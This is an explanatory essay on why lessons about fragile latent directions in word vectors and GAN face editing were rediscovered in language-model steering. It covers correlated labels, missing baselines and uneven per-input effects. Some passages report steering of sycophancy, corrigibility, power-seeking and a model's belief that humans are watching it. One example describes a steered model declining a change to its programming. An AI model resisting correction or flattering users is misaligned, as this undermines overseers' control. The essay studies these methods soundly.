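# Why lessons about the fragility of latent directions did not carry over to language-model steering

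## Latent directions, steering vectors and four explanations to be tested

A latent direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal numbers that researchers take to represent one concept, such as smiling or honesty. Adding it to those numbers while the network runs tends to push the output toward the concept, with no retraining. Researchers developed the idea on word vectors from 2013 and on image generators from 2015, and by 2020 they had documented many ways in which it fails. From 2023, people working on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, used the same operation and called it "steering". From 2024 they reported similar failures, often as new findings. Four things could explain this. The people working on steering may not be the ones who did the earlier work, or authors may have cited the old successes without the old criticisms. Language models may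 really be different from the earlier systems. Or the field may reward demonstrations more than checks.

### Word vectors and latent space

A neural network computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A list of two numbers can represent a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 300 can represent a point in a 300-dimensional space, where the same arithmetic applies. A model's latent space is the space in which it represents words, images or text as vectors, and its activations are the numbers it computes internally for a particular input.

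The standard example comes from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They took the vectors that a language model had learned for individual words, subtracted "man" from "king", added "woman", and landed very close to "queen". The offset from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the offset from "king" to "queen", so it seems to have a meaning (female rather than male) that does not depend on the starting word. Using offsets like this, they correctly answered almost 40% of their grammatical analogy questions.

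In the same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built a larger test, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, and set out the procedure for answering them. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", they computed biggest − big + small, then picked the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result, excluding the three words in the question. One of their models got 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions exactly right. Critics later put a lot of weight on the exclusion of the question words, which can seem like a minor detail.

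### Difference in means and the steering step

Words come ready-made as single vectors. Smiling and honesty do not, so researchers usually average over examples. Write h⁺ for the activations on examples that have the concept and h⁻ for the activations on examples that lack it. The difference in means is then

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

and the steering step adds it to the activations h of some new input:

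h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. In a language model, the added vector is called a steering vector. The examples often come in contrast pairs, two inputs that ideally differ only in the concept of interest.

Suppose a very small model has two numbers per input, and someone feeds it three pairs of sentences, one polite and one rude in each pair. (The figures are invented.)

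| Pair | Polite | Rude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (5, 2) | (0, 2) | (5, 0) |
| C | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector v is (3, 1). A new sentence has activations (1, 0), close to the rude examples. With α = 1, the steering step moves the activations to (4, 1), close to the polite examples. With α = −1, it moves them to (−2, −1). With α = 3, it moves them to (10, 3), where the first number is twice as large as in any polite example the model has processed. Real models have far more numbers than this. GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,600 at each position in the text.

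Even this toy example shows how steering can go wrong. Using only pair A would give the direction (1, 1), while using only pair B would give (5, 0), which is 45 degrees away. If the second number tracks sentence length, then the polite examples happen to be longer, and v adds length along with politeness. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether later parts of the network use the first number to set the tone or merely carry it along.

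The method is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, distinguish a weak version, in which some features are linear, from a strong version, in which all of them are, and find much better support for the weak one. Steering does not require the strong version, but it does require the direction used to mean about the same thing across inputs, which the weak version does not guarantee.

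### Image generators and classifiers

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied the word arithmetic to images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to turn a list of random numbers into an image while a second learns to tell those images from real photographs. They added and subtracted the lists that produced different faces, and the results produced new faces with the expected combinations of features.

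A month later, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) used the difference in means in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. For each labelled feature, such as eyeglasses or bangs, they subtracted the average latent vector of images without the feature from the average for images with it, and called the result a visual attribute vector. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, computed a "smile vector" the same way and set up an online service that used it to add or remove smiles in pictures.

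In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) used a linear classifier to find their directions. They trained it to separate, for example, faces with glasses from faces without, and took the direction n perpendicular to the boundary. They then edited a face with latent vector z by computing z + αn, the same operation as adding a scaled steering vector to a language model's activations. The edits worked well near the boundary, but faces moved more than about 5 units away from it no longer looked like the same person.

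Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied the idea to networks that classify images. Their concept activation vector (CAV) is also the direction at right angles to a linear boundary, here between a network's activations on examples of a concept and its activations on random examples. They used it to measure, for example, how much the score for "zebra" rises when the activations move slightly along the "striped" direction, and did not edit the images. They pointed out that a batch of random pictures also yields a CAV, though a meaningless one, so they retrained each vector many times, typically 500, and kept only concepts whose scores stayed consistent.

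### The founding steering papers

The phrase "steering vector" is slightly older than the 2023 work. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched by trial and correction for a vector that would make a small GPT-2 model produce one chosen sentence, and they found one for nearly every sentence they tried. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant and shop reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and used the difference to turn "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". At higher strengths, the text became repetitive. Their method needed a separate search for every sentence. The methods that became popular in 2023 needed less computation, and four papers established the approach.

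In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make models repeat fewer popular misconceptions. They trained probes (small classifiers that read a property from activations) on the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They selected the heads whose probes best distinguished true answers from false ones, and shifted those heads' activations toward "true" while the model wrote. Shifting along the difference in means worked better than shifting along the probes' own directions. They reported that truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions.

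*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single contrast pair, such as "Love" and "Hate", can be enough to make a steering vector. The method, Activation Addition, runs the model on both prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the scaled difference while the model continues an unrelated prompt. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. The authors concluded that they could control topic and sentiment while preserving performance elsewhere. They adopted the working hypothesis that a love–hate direction stays approximately the same "across a broad class of inputs", but limited their causal claim to the contexts they had examined. They also disclosed that they had chosen to show vectors that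 worked well, after some iteration over contrast pairs, and listed some that failed in an appendix.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, had the broadest aims of the four, including work on honesty, power-seeking, emotion, fairness and memorisation. They typically collected activations on 5 to 128 stimuli per task, took differences between pairs, and extracted the direction along which those differences vary most. They used this "reading vector" to detect a concept, and added or subtracted it to control the model. They reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also warned that a direction that works for reading may not work for control. They noted that a fixed vector pushes the model the same way whatever the input, and that a vector computed separately for each input did considerably better.

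Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, returned to the plain difference in means but used hundreds of contrast pairs to reduce noise. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with the letters of different answers. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction), on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, and claimed consistent steering on all seven with little loss of general ability. The corrigibility results support this claim. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with the vector added and fell to 0.45 with it subtracted. The sycophancy results for the same model do not show consistent steering, because the score fell from 0.63 to 0.56 with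 the vector subtracted and also fell, to 0.60, with it added. With only fifty test questions, however, the drop of 0.03 is weak evidence that adding the vector reduces sycophancy.

### What counts as fragility

Fragility, for a latent direction, is the tendency of its effect to weaken, reverse or bring side effects when the examples, inputs, model or test change. Five forms of it turn up in both the older and the newer work:

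- A direction taken from one example or one pair depends heavily on which one it was, and a direction averaged over many examples picks up whatever else those examples have in common.
- A test makes the direction look better than it is, because nobody compared it with something trivial that would have scored nearly as well.
- The differences within individual pairs point in different directions, so that the average helps on some inputs and backfires on others.
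- A direction separates examples well but comes out different on retraining, or does little when someone adds it to the activations.
- Someone removes a direction in order to delete a concept, and the concept remains readable from the numbers that are left.

Language-model researchers largely rediscovered the first four lessons on their own. The last is an exception, because researchers working on concept removal remembered it. Any explanation of why the other lessons were forgotten should also explain why this one was remembered.

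Moving too far along a direction is another weakness, but it is a poor test of whether lessons carried over. Shen and colleagues lost the identity of the face, Subramani and colleagues got repeated words, and Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers because the text got worse. Researchers didn't need earlier work to learn this, presumably because anyone who turns α up sees the damage within minutes. The other weaknesses stay hidden unless someone tests for them, so it matters much more whether warnings about them carry over. A warning has carried over if later authors test for the weakness or design around it, whether or not they cite the earlier work. This can be hard to judge. When Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs, they may have been applying an old lesson or reacting to the limits they saw in Activation Addition, which they described as inconsistent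 across behaviours and not robust to different prompts.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

No published study seems to have tested these explanations against one another, so any verdict has to be inferred from author lists, references, dates and results. More than one explanation may be partly right.

**A change of researchers.** Much of what a field learns about its methods is recorded only in a sentence about averaging, or kept as a lab habit, and is lost when the researchers leave. If this is what happened, the lessons should have survived wherever researchers stayed. One place to check is the work of Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who co-wrote both the concept activation vector paper and *Inference-Time Intervention*. If *Inference-Time Intervention* kept the earlier paper's practice of retraining a vector hundreds of times, that would favour this explanation; if it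 did not, turnover cannot be the only cause.

**Selective citation.** If this explanation is right, steering researchers knew the older literature for its successes, and their papers should cite its demonstrations but omit the critiques of those same demonstrations. Missing critiques alone would be weak evidence, since researchers who had never encountered the older field would omit them too. Turner and colleagues do cite one of the demonstrations, the smile vector.

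**Real differences between the models.** A GAN turns one vector, drawn from a known bell-shaped distribution, into one picture. A language model computes new activations at every layer for every word or word fragment, and a steering vector enters partway through. Results about GANs might not apply to language models, in which case ignoring them was reasonable. If this explanation is right, the old failures should not recur in language models, or should recur in another form. If they recur in the same form, the explanation is wrong about the models, but it could still describe what researchers believed in 2023. A mistaken belief that the old results were irrelevant would have been enough to keep people from looking them up.

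**Rewards for demonstrations over checks.** Researchers get more attention for a new method with striking examples than for a careful test of somebody else's method. If this explains what happened, checks should come late and from other groups, even where the original authors knew the warning. Late checks by other groups are weak evidence on their own, because some delay is unavoidable and outsiders eventually check most methods. The explanation would gain real support if the original authors had described a weakness in writing and could have tested it with little effort, but did not.

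## Warnings from image generators about single examples and correlated labels

In 2015 and 2016, researchers working on image generators described the problems with taking a direction from a single example, or from examples whose labels tend to occur together, and found a remedy for each. One of the founding steering papers did not use the first remedy, but its successor restored it within months. Steering researchers used the second remedy, but a closely related bias still appeared.

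### One example against many

Radford and colleagues gave the first warning in a single sentence. Arithmetic on generated faces gave "unstable" results with one face per concept, but consistent results when they averaged the latent vectors of three faces per concept. They gave no measurements, and the remark reads more like a practical tip than a finding.

Averaging helps because the errors in different examples point in different directions. Write the difference within the i-th pair of examples as

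dᵢ = v + eᵢ

where v is the direction someone wants and eᵢ is everything else that happens to differ within that pair, such as hair and lighting in pictures, or wording and length in text. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of n differences keeps all of v, while the leftover error shrinks by a factor of √n. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random error is nearly at right angles to v, so the angle θ between the estimate and the true direction is given roughly by

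tan θ = r / √n

where r is the length of a typical error divided by the length of v. Suppose r is 3 (an invented figure). One pair then gives a direction about 72 degrees away from the right one, three pairs give 60 degrees, and 290 pairs give 10 degrees. With r = 1, a single pair is already within 45 degrees and three pairs are within 30. Radford and colleagues found three faces sufficient, so either their errors were fairly small or a recognisable face is a forgiving test.

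Turner and colleagues used one pair of prompts per steering vector in Activation Addition, and presented this as an advantage. One pair is quick to try, and they contrasted their two samples with the dozens that Inference-Time Intervention needs. They had some reason to expect one pair to work, because two short prompts can differ in very little. Two random faces differ in almost everything, so r should be smaller for prompts. In one test, they made each vector from a single word naming a topic, and steering made the text more relevant to every topic they tried except art.

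Instead of averaging, they tried different pairs, and they found most of their showcase pairs within minutes. They thought twelve of the resulting vectors each showed a distinct ability. They left out one because its first three completions were unimpressive, and for each of the others they printed the most compelling of the first three. Selecting this way finds good vectors, but it doesn't show how often a new pair will work.

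A single pair also leaves no way to separate the concept from the wording. One of their wedding vectors came from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The two sentences differ both in whether the speaker constantly talks about weddings and in whether they contain a negation.

About four months later, Panickssery and colleagues used from 290 pairs (for corrigibility) to 1,000 (for hallucination and sycophancy). They averaged over many pairs to reduce noise, which is also why averaging had worked for faces, though they did not cite the face work. Alexander Turner was an author of both steering papers, so he helped correct his own earlier work.

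Comparing the two papers does not isolate the effect of using hundreds of pairs instead of one, because Panickssery and colleagues also changed the model, the prompt format and the positions at which they added the vector. They also steered traits like sycophancy, which are harder to capture in a pair of words than weddings are. Still, losing this lesson seems to have done little harm. Two of the other founding papers pooled many examples from the start, and anyone who tries a second pair and gets a different result has a strong hint that the problem is relying on a single pair.

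### Why removing smiles added male features

Averaging cannot remove an error that most of the examples share. If every pair in a dataset contrasts a plain statement with a negated one, averaging a thousand pairs will still leave the effect of negation in the result. In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, Larsen and co-authors warned that the difference in means would have trouble with attributes that usually occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. They also saw that being male and having a moustache went together in their edited faces, and attributed this to their dataset, CelebA. It contains 202,599 photographs of faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels.

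White credited them with this point and then found a less obvious case. The online service that added and removed smiles also changed people's apparent sex, and removing a smile made a face look more male. Women in CelebA smile more often than men. The table gives White's breakdown of the photographs, with the last column calculated from the others.

| | Male | Not male | Total | Share male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
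| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% | 35% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% | 48% |

(White's caption says that men smile 42% of the time and others 58%. Those are the shares of men and others in the dataset. From the cells of the table, the smile rates are 40% and 53%.)

White did not calculate how large the effect should be, but the table is enough for an estimate. Assume that the latent vector of a face is a simple sum: a common starting point b, plus s if the person is smiling, plus m if the person is male, plus noise that averages out. Then

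mean(smiling) = b + s + 0.35m

mean(not smiling) = b + 0.48m

and the difference in means is

s − 0.13m

The smile vector is therefore s − 0.13m, where s is the smile direction and m is the male direction. Adding it makes a face smile and look slightly more female. Subtracting it removes the smile and makes the face look slightly more male, as White observed. Averaging over more photographs with the same mix of labels would not help, because the 0.13 comes from that mix.

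White's remedy was to copy images until the groups balanced. One way to do this is to repeat the smiling men until they count for as much as the smiling women (31 against 31) and the unsmiling men until they match the unsmiling women (27 against 27). Men then make up half of both groups, and the difference in means becomes

(b + s + 0.5m) − (b + 0.5m) = s

Copying images to balance the labels cancels the male direction, because an image that appears twice has twice the weight in the mean. In White's example pictures, the balanced vector removed the smile without changing the person's apparent sex.

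The same problem is much stronger for smiling and open mouths. In CelebA, 36% of the faces have both, 40% have neither, and 12% have each one alone. So 75% of smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with 23% of the others, and by the same arithmetic a plain smile vector contains about 0.52 of the open-mouth direction. This correlation comes more from faces themselves than from an accident of sampling, but White balanced it out anyway, which gave separate controls for the smile and the mouth.

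Balancing works only if someone knows about the unwanted attribute and has labels for it. White's vector for sharpening blurry pictures also made them brighter, apparently because the people who labelled CelebA were more likely to call a dark picture blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so White could not balance for it. White instead blurred a large set of images with a filter and took the difference between the mean of the originals and the mean of the blurred copies. Each copy was otherwise identical to its original, so brightness cancelled out without being labelled.

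That second remedy is essentially a set of contrast pairs. Panickssery and colleagues later gave a similar justification for their own pairs, which was that if the question stays the same and only the answer changes, the other variables should cancel. They may well have arrived at this independently, but their design applied the same lesson.

### Entangled attributes in later image work

Image researchers kept finding the same problem after 2016, and their remedies became more geometric. Shen and colleagues measured how much their face directions overlapped, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was 0.49 between the directions for older and male, 0.52 between male and eyeglasses, and 0.38 between older and eyeglasses. Between smiling and male it was −0.10, the same sign as the overlap in White's table.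 Shen and colleagues traced the pattern partly to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

When they made a face older, it also tended to become male. To prevent this, they subtracted from the age direction n₁ the part that lies along the gender direction n₂:

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

Here n₁ · n₂, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, is 0.49, so the new direction is the age direction minus 0.49 times the gender direction. It is perpendicular to the gender direction, and moving along it aged the face without changing its apparent sex.

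Subtracting one direction's projection onto another needs no relabelling or copying, but it failed in one important case. StyleGAN, a later image generator, converts its random input into a second latent space called W before generating an image. Moving along the age direction in W sometimes added eyeglasses, even though that direction was nearly at right angles to the eyeglasses direction. The projection was almost zero, so subtracting it had little effect. A small cosine between two directions is therefore poor evidence that one attribute can change without the other. The follow-up paper, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), adds the condition that projection works only if the attributes occupy independent parts of the space, and describes exceptions as rare in high dimensions.

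Correlated labels could cause much uglier changes than an unwanted pair of glasses. In *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets*, Prabhu, Yap and colleagues (2019) moved pictures of various people along a direction computed from CelebA's "attractive" label. As the strength rose, Barack Obama and Leonardo DiCaprio both turned into something close to white blonde women. Across pairs of attributes, they found a correlation of −0.74 between how strongly two labels went together in the dataset and how far apart their directions were, so labels that co-occurred more tended to have closer directions. They proposed correcting for this by subtracting a small, weighted amount of each related attribute's direction.

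Prabhu and colleagues were correcting the plain, unbalanced difference in means, which they took from the demonstration code for Glow, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2018. Glow came out two years after White's paper, in the same field, and used photographs from the same source. So even people who edited faces did not reliably pass on the warning about correlated labels, and a move from images to language cannot be the only reason such warnings get lost.

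Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, needed cleaner directions because they wanted to know whether skin colour, hair length or some other attribute causes errors in software that classifies faces by gender. That test requires faces that differ in only one respect, but shortening the hair in their generated faces also made them look more masculine. Making the hair direction perpendicular to the others removed this change in the example they show. They did not assume that it had worked for every image, so they paid people to rate each one on eight attributes, with five ratings per attribute and about 520,000 in total. They used the raters' judgement wherever it differed from the generator's settings. They also suspected that earrings, which they had not asked the raters about, might be affecting the results.

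In 2023, *GANalyzer* still described age and glasses as attributes that image generators usually entangle. It includes an easy check, which is to average the latent vectors of many faces that share an attribute, generate an image from that average, and see what else appears in it.

### Testing steering vectors one question at a time

By 2024, steering researchers were averaging over hundreds of pairs, so noise was less of a worry. Earlier papers had mostly reported averages over a set of questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined how well these vectors work on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

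They used the recipe of Panickssery and colleagues on 40 datasets. Most came from a collection of questions that a language model had written to test other models for particular opinions, personality traits and goals. Panickssery and colleagues had used the rest. A typical question presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it, with the choices "(A): No" and "(B): Yes". They made steering vectors from 40% of each dataset, chose settings on 10%, and tested on the remaining half. The main experiments used the models Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

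For each test question, they took the model's raw score for the letter of the target answer and subtracted its raw score for the other letter. They repeated this at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line through the results. The line's slope is the question's steerability. A slope of 2 means that each extra unit of steering raises the target answer's lead by 2. A negative slope means that steering toward the target answer makes it less likely, and they called such questions anti-steerable.

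An average over questions can hide many cases where a steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose the slope is 2 for half of the questions in a dataset and −1 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5, so the vector appears to work in a chart of averages, even though it steers the wrong way on half the questions.

Something close to this happened in the real data. In all of the datasets, the slopes varied widely between questions and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. Corrigibility was one of the better cases, with slopes in a single cluster around a high middle value, which fits the good corrigibility results in the earlier paper. Preference for immediate reward was one of the worse ones, with two separate clusters. For that behaviour in Llama-2-7b-Chat, Panickssery and colleagues had reported an average score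 of 0.40 with the vector subtracted and 0.73 with it added, which looks like good control. (Their score without steering was 0.75, however, so adding the vector had not helped.)

Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues checked whether they had steered these at the wrong layer by repeating the search over layers for the worst datasets. The best layer was almost always the one they had already used. They did not determine which of the remaining explanations is right. These include poor datasets, a behaviour that the model does not represent as one direction, and a label that covers several distinct behaviours.

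They also tested whether a vector made under one prompt works under another. For a dataset about whether the model believes that humans are watching it, they put "You believe you are being watched by humans" before the question or in the system prompt. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked under the new ones too, although steering was weaker on average. The rank correlation between how well vectors worked under the original and new prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer tended to be worse when the new prompt had changed the model's unsteered behaviour a lot, though this relationship was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). If it holds, it would be a problem for steering, because people mostly want to produce behaviour that the model does not already show.

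### Balanced data and the bias that remained

Contrast pairs of this kind have a built-in correlated label, the answer letter. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the last letter, so the difference between their activations contains both the behaviour and the difference between "A" and "B". Panickssery and colleagues had noted that the activations always separate by letter. If the target answer is A in 60% of the pairs, the letter difference is added in 60% of them and subtracted in 40%, so the averaged steering vector contains 0.2 of it. With an even split, it cancels. The calculation is the same as White's for smiles, with letters in place of men and women.

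Tan and colleagues randomised which letter carried the target answer, and did the same with "Yes" and "No" where those were the choices, to avoid extracting a vector for the letter A. They did not cite the image work, and shuffling answer positions is an ordinary precaution with multiple-choice questions, so this is probably another case of researchers reaching the same remedy independently.

The bias still appeared in many datasets, where the vector worked much better when the target answer was in one position than in the other. The corrigibility vector worked better when the target answer was B, and a vector for the model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. Neither letter was consistently better across datasets. Steering generally worked better toward "Yes" than toward "No", but this varied a lot. These two factors explained much of the variation between questions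 in some datasets, but in others most of it had no known cause.

Language models are also known to favour certain answer positions before any steering, and Tan and colleagues distinguished this bias from the one they found. A model that favours A has a higher starting score whenever the target answer is A, and shifting all the scores can correct for this. The new bias is in the slope, which is how far the score moves per unit of steering, and shifting the scores does not change the slope.

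Balanced data probably fail to prevent this because the smile calculation assumes that a face is a simple sum in which smiling contributes the same s for everyone. Balancing removes the male direction from the vector, but it can't make the vector suit men and women equally well if their smiles differ. An invented example with two numbers shows the same problem in steering. Suppose the difference within a pair is (4, 0) when the target answer is "Yes" and (0, 1) when it is "No", and the model uses only the first number for "Yes" questions and only the second for "No" questions. A balanced dataset gives the average, (2, 0.5). Adding it moves the "Yes" questions by 2 and the "No" questions by 0.5, so the effect is four times larger on the "Yes" questions even though the data are balanced.

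White's vector was contaminated, and balancing the examples fixed it. Tan and colleagues found a vector whose effect depends on the input even after balancing. They were probably right to call this type of bias new, at least for language models, although it was already known that a direction may track something other than its label.

All of their main tests used multiple-choice questions, and a bias toward the letter B has no direct counterpart when a model writes freely. They cite earlier findings that multiple-choice and free-form results generally agree, but the share of anti-steerable inputs could be quite different in ordinary conversation. They also tested only two models, although behaviours that were hard to steer in one tended to be hard to steer in the other.

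The old remedy seemed to work on faces and fell short on text, but this may not reflect a real difference between image generators and language models, because the two fields tested it differently. White showed the balanced smile vector on example pictures and gave no separate figures for men and women, whereas Tan and colleagues measured the strength of the effect question by question. The smile vector might also have turned out to be uneven if someone had measured its effect face by face.

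## Missing baselines in word analogies and in steering

A direction can also look better than it is because nobody has compared it with something simpler. In word analogies, part of the apparent success came from a rule about which answers were allowed. In steering, researchers were slow to compare directions broadly with the obvious alternative, prompting the model.

### How the exclusion rule can produce "queen"

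An analogy question has the form "a is to a* as b is to what?" In the standard example, a is "man", a* is "woman" and b is "king". The answer is the word x that maximises

cos(x, a* − a + b), where x is not a, a* or b

No person would answer "king" to this question, but the exclusion can produce the right answer on its own. Take these invented vectors, for which a* − a + b is (4, 4, 1):

| Word | Vector | Cosine with (4, 4, 1) |
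|---|---|---|
| king | (4, 4, 0) | 0.98 |
| queen | (5, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| castle | (1, 5, 0) | 0.82 |
| woman | (4, 0, 1) | 0.72 |
| man | (4, 0, 0) | 0.70 |

The nearest word is "king", but the rule excludes it, so the answer is "queen". Yet the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, −1, 0), which is at right angles to the step from "man" to "woman", (0, 0, 1), so the two pairs have no common direction. "Queen" is the answer because it is the closest remaining word to "king", and subtracting the man–woman step instead of adding it would give the same result.

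A little algebra shows where the score comes from. Call the correct answer b*, and write o₁ = a* − a and o₂ = b* − b for the two offsets. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

(b + o₁) · b* = b · b* + o₁ · b + o₁ · o₂

Only the last term measures whether the offsets agree. The first measures how similar "king" and "queen" are, and in the invented example it accounts for the whole score (32 + 0 + 0). Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out this decomposition and applied it to a widely used set of word vectors. Across 40 kinds of relation, the first term was large, and the last was positive but almost always smaller.

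### Linzen's baselines

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, had already made the same objection in words: scores on the test depend both on how consistent the offsets are and on which words happen to be neighbours. He used Mikolov and colleagues' own questions, in 14 categories, and three sets of word vectors trained with different context window sizes. When the question's own words were not excluded as answers, the nearest word was b for 93% of the questions and a* for another 5%.

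He then proposed baselines that use less information than the full rule. One ignores a and returns the word closest to a* + b. Another ignores both a and a* and returns the nearest neighbour of b. The table gives the overall accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from the gaps he published between the full rule and the baselines.

| Context on each side | Full rule | Ignoring a | Nearest neighbour of b |
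|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

With five words of context, a method that doesn't use the offset gets 40% of the full rule's score. The remaining 60% is not trivial, and the full rule beat the baselines in every category. But ranking the three sets of vectors by accuracy alone would put the set with two words of context last, even though it has the most evidence of consistent offsets.

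The averages also hide big differences between categories. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of the singular was correct 70% of the time, and reversing the offset still gave the correct answer 45% of the time. Questions like these mostly test whether words such as "banana" and "bananas" are close together.

As a second check, Linzen reversed the questions. If the offset from a city to its state is consistent, going from the state back to the city should work equally well, because the offset is the same with its sign changed. Accuracy for US cities fell from 69% to 17%. Much of that drop is probably because many cities share a state, but accuracy for well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though no two of them share a country. Across categories, the change in the full rule's accuracy correlated with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline's accuracy (r = 0.72).

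### What the rule did to published claims

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the test without the exclusion, which they called the "honest" version, on a harder set of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. The most common answer was again b, and the correct word was about as unlikely as any other. With the exclusion restored, accuracy was highest when the correct word was close to the words in the question.

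To illustrate how irregular the offsets are, they also used each of ten pairs like "tell" and "retell" to find the word that relates to "marry" in the same way. Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". The others led to words such as "marrying", "eloped" and "fiancée". The exclusion also sometimes made the test too hard. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the rule forbids.

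Rogers and colleagues thought the answer stays at b because the offset is usually small, as in the invented example above. Fournier and colleagues found that real offsets are about as long as the word vectors. According to their analysis, adding the offset to b moves away from every word in the vocabulary, so no other word ends up nearer to the result than b.

The exclusion did the most harm in research on social bias. A well-known example is in the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, reran this query and others like it with and without the exclusion. On Mikolov and colleagues' questions, allowing the input words as answers cut accuracy from 74% to 21%. On the bias queries, it changed the answers:

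| Query | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |

The software could not have returned "doctor" under the usual rule, so a different answer is not evidence of bias. The unrestricted test does return "doctor", as the last column shows, but it returns b for most questions on any subject, so this result doesn't show that the vectors are fair. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases but object to using analogies to find them.

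They also showed how much researchers' choices could affect the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a second method, which considered only the 50,000 most common words. For "man is to doctor as woman is to", it returned "midwife". The answer changed to "gynecologist" once the list was long enough to include that word, which is number 51,839. Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran a query backwards in the first version of a 2019 paper on racial bias, and still found an answer to report as evidence of the bias they expected.

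Although the analogy test was flawed, the word vectors did contain some of the regularity it was supposed to measure. Fournier and colleagues compared true offsets, such as France to Paris and China to Beijing, with shuffled ones, such as France to Beijing. If "capital of" has its own direction, the true offsets should be more nearly parallel to each other than the shuffled ones are, and they were in several standard sets of word vectors.

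These warnings spread slowly even among people who worked on word vectors. The 2013 paper and several later ones mentioned the exclusion, but Nissim and colleagues believed it was not widely known in the field, and the response to their first draft confirmed this. In 2020, *Sentence Analogies*, by Zhu and de Melo, still described the analogy task as one of the most common ways to assess word vectors, and gave the rule with the exclusion.

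### Early tests of steering

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that steering research relied too much on subjective demonstrations. They wanted evaluations to use open-ended text instead of multiple choice, account for the probabilities the model assigns to its words, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include an informative baseline, meaning the same model without steering. They acknowledged that most existing measures already had such a baseline.

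To illustrate the problem with multiple choice, they steered a model with the corrigibility vector of Panickssery and colleagues and asked whether it would authorise a change to its programming to make its tone more formal. When the prompt listed the answers "Yes" and "No", the model authorised the change. When they left out the list, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

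They then retested two of the founding methods on Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour they took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write continuations that matched the behaviour or opposed it. A good vector should make the matching continuations more likely and the opposing ones less likely. They reported the changes in log-likelihood on a rescaled axis. In the quarter of cases where the unsteered model was furthest from the desired behaviour, Inference-Time Intervention raised truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered untruthful ones by the same amount. The corrigibility vector lowered the opposing continuations by 0.04 but also lowered the matching ones by 0.01. The vector for preferring immediate rewards lowered both too, by 0.05 and 0.02.

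These results are a reason to doubt the multiple-choice scores, though not a strong one. Llama might never have written GPT-4's continuations, so a change in their likelihood may be a poor guide to what the steered model would write. The retest also did not compare steering with prompting, so it could not show whether steering was worth using.

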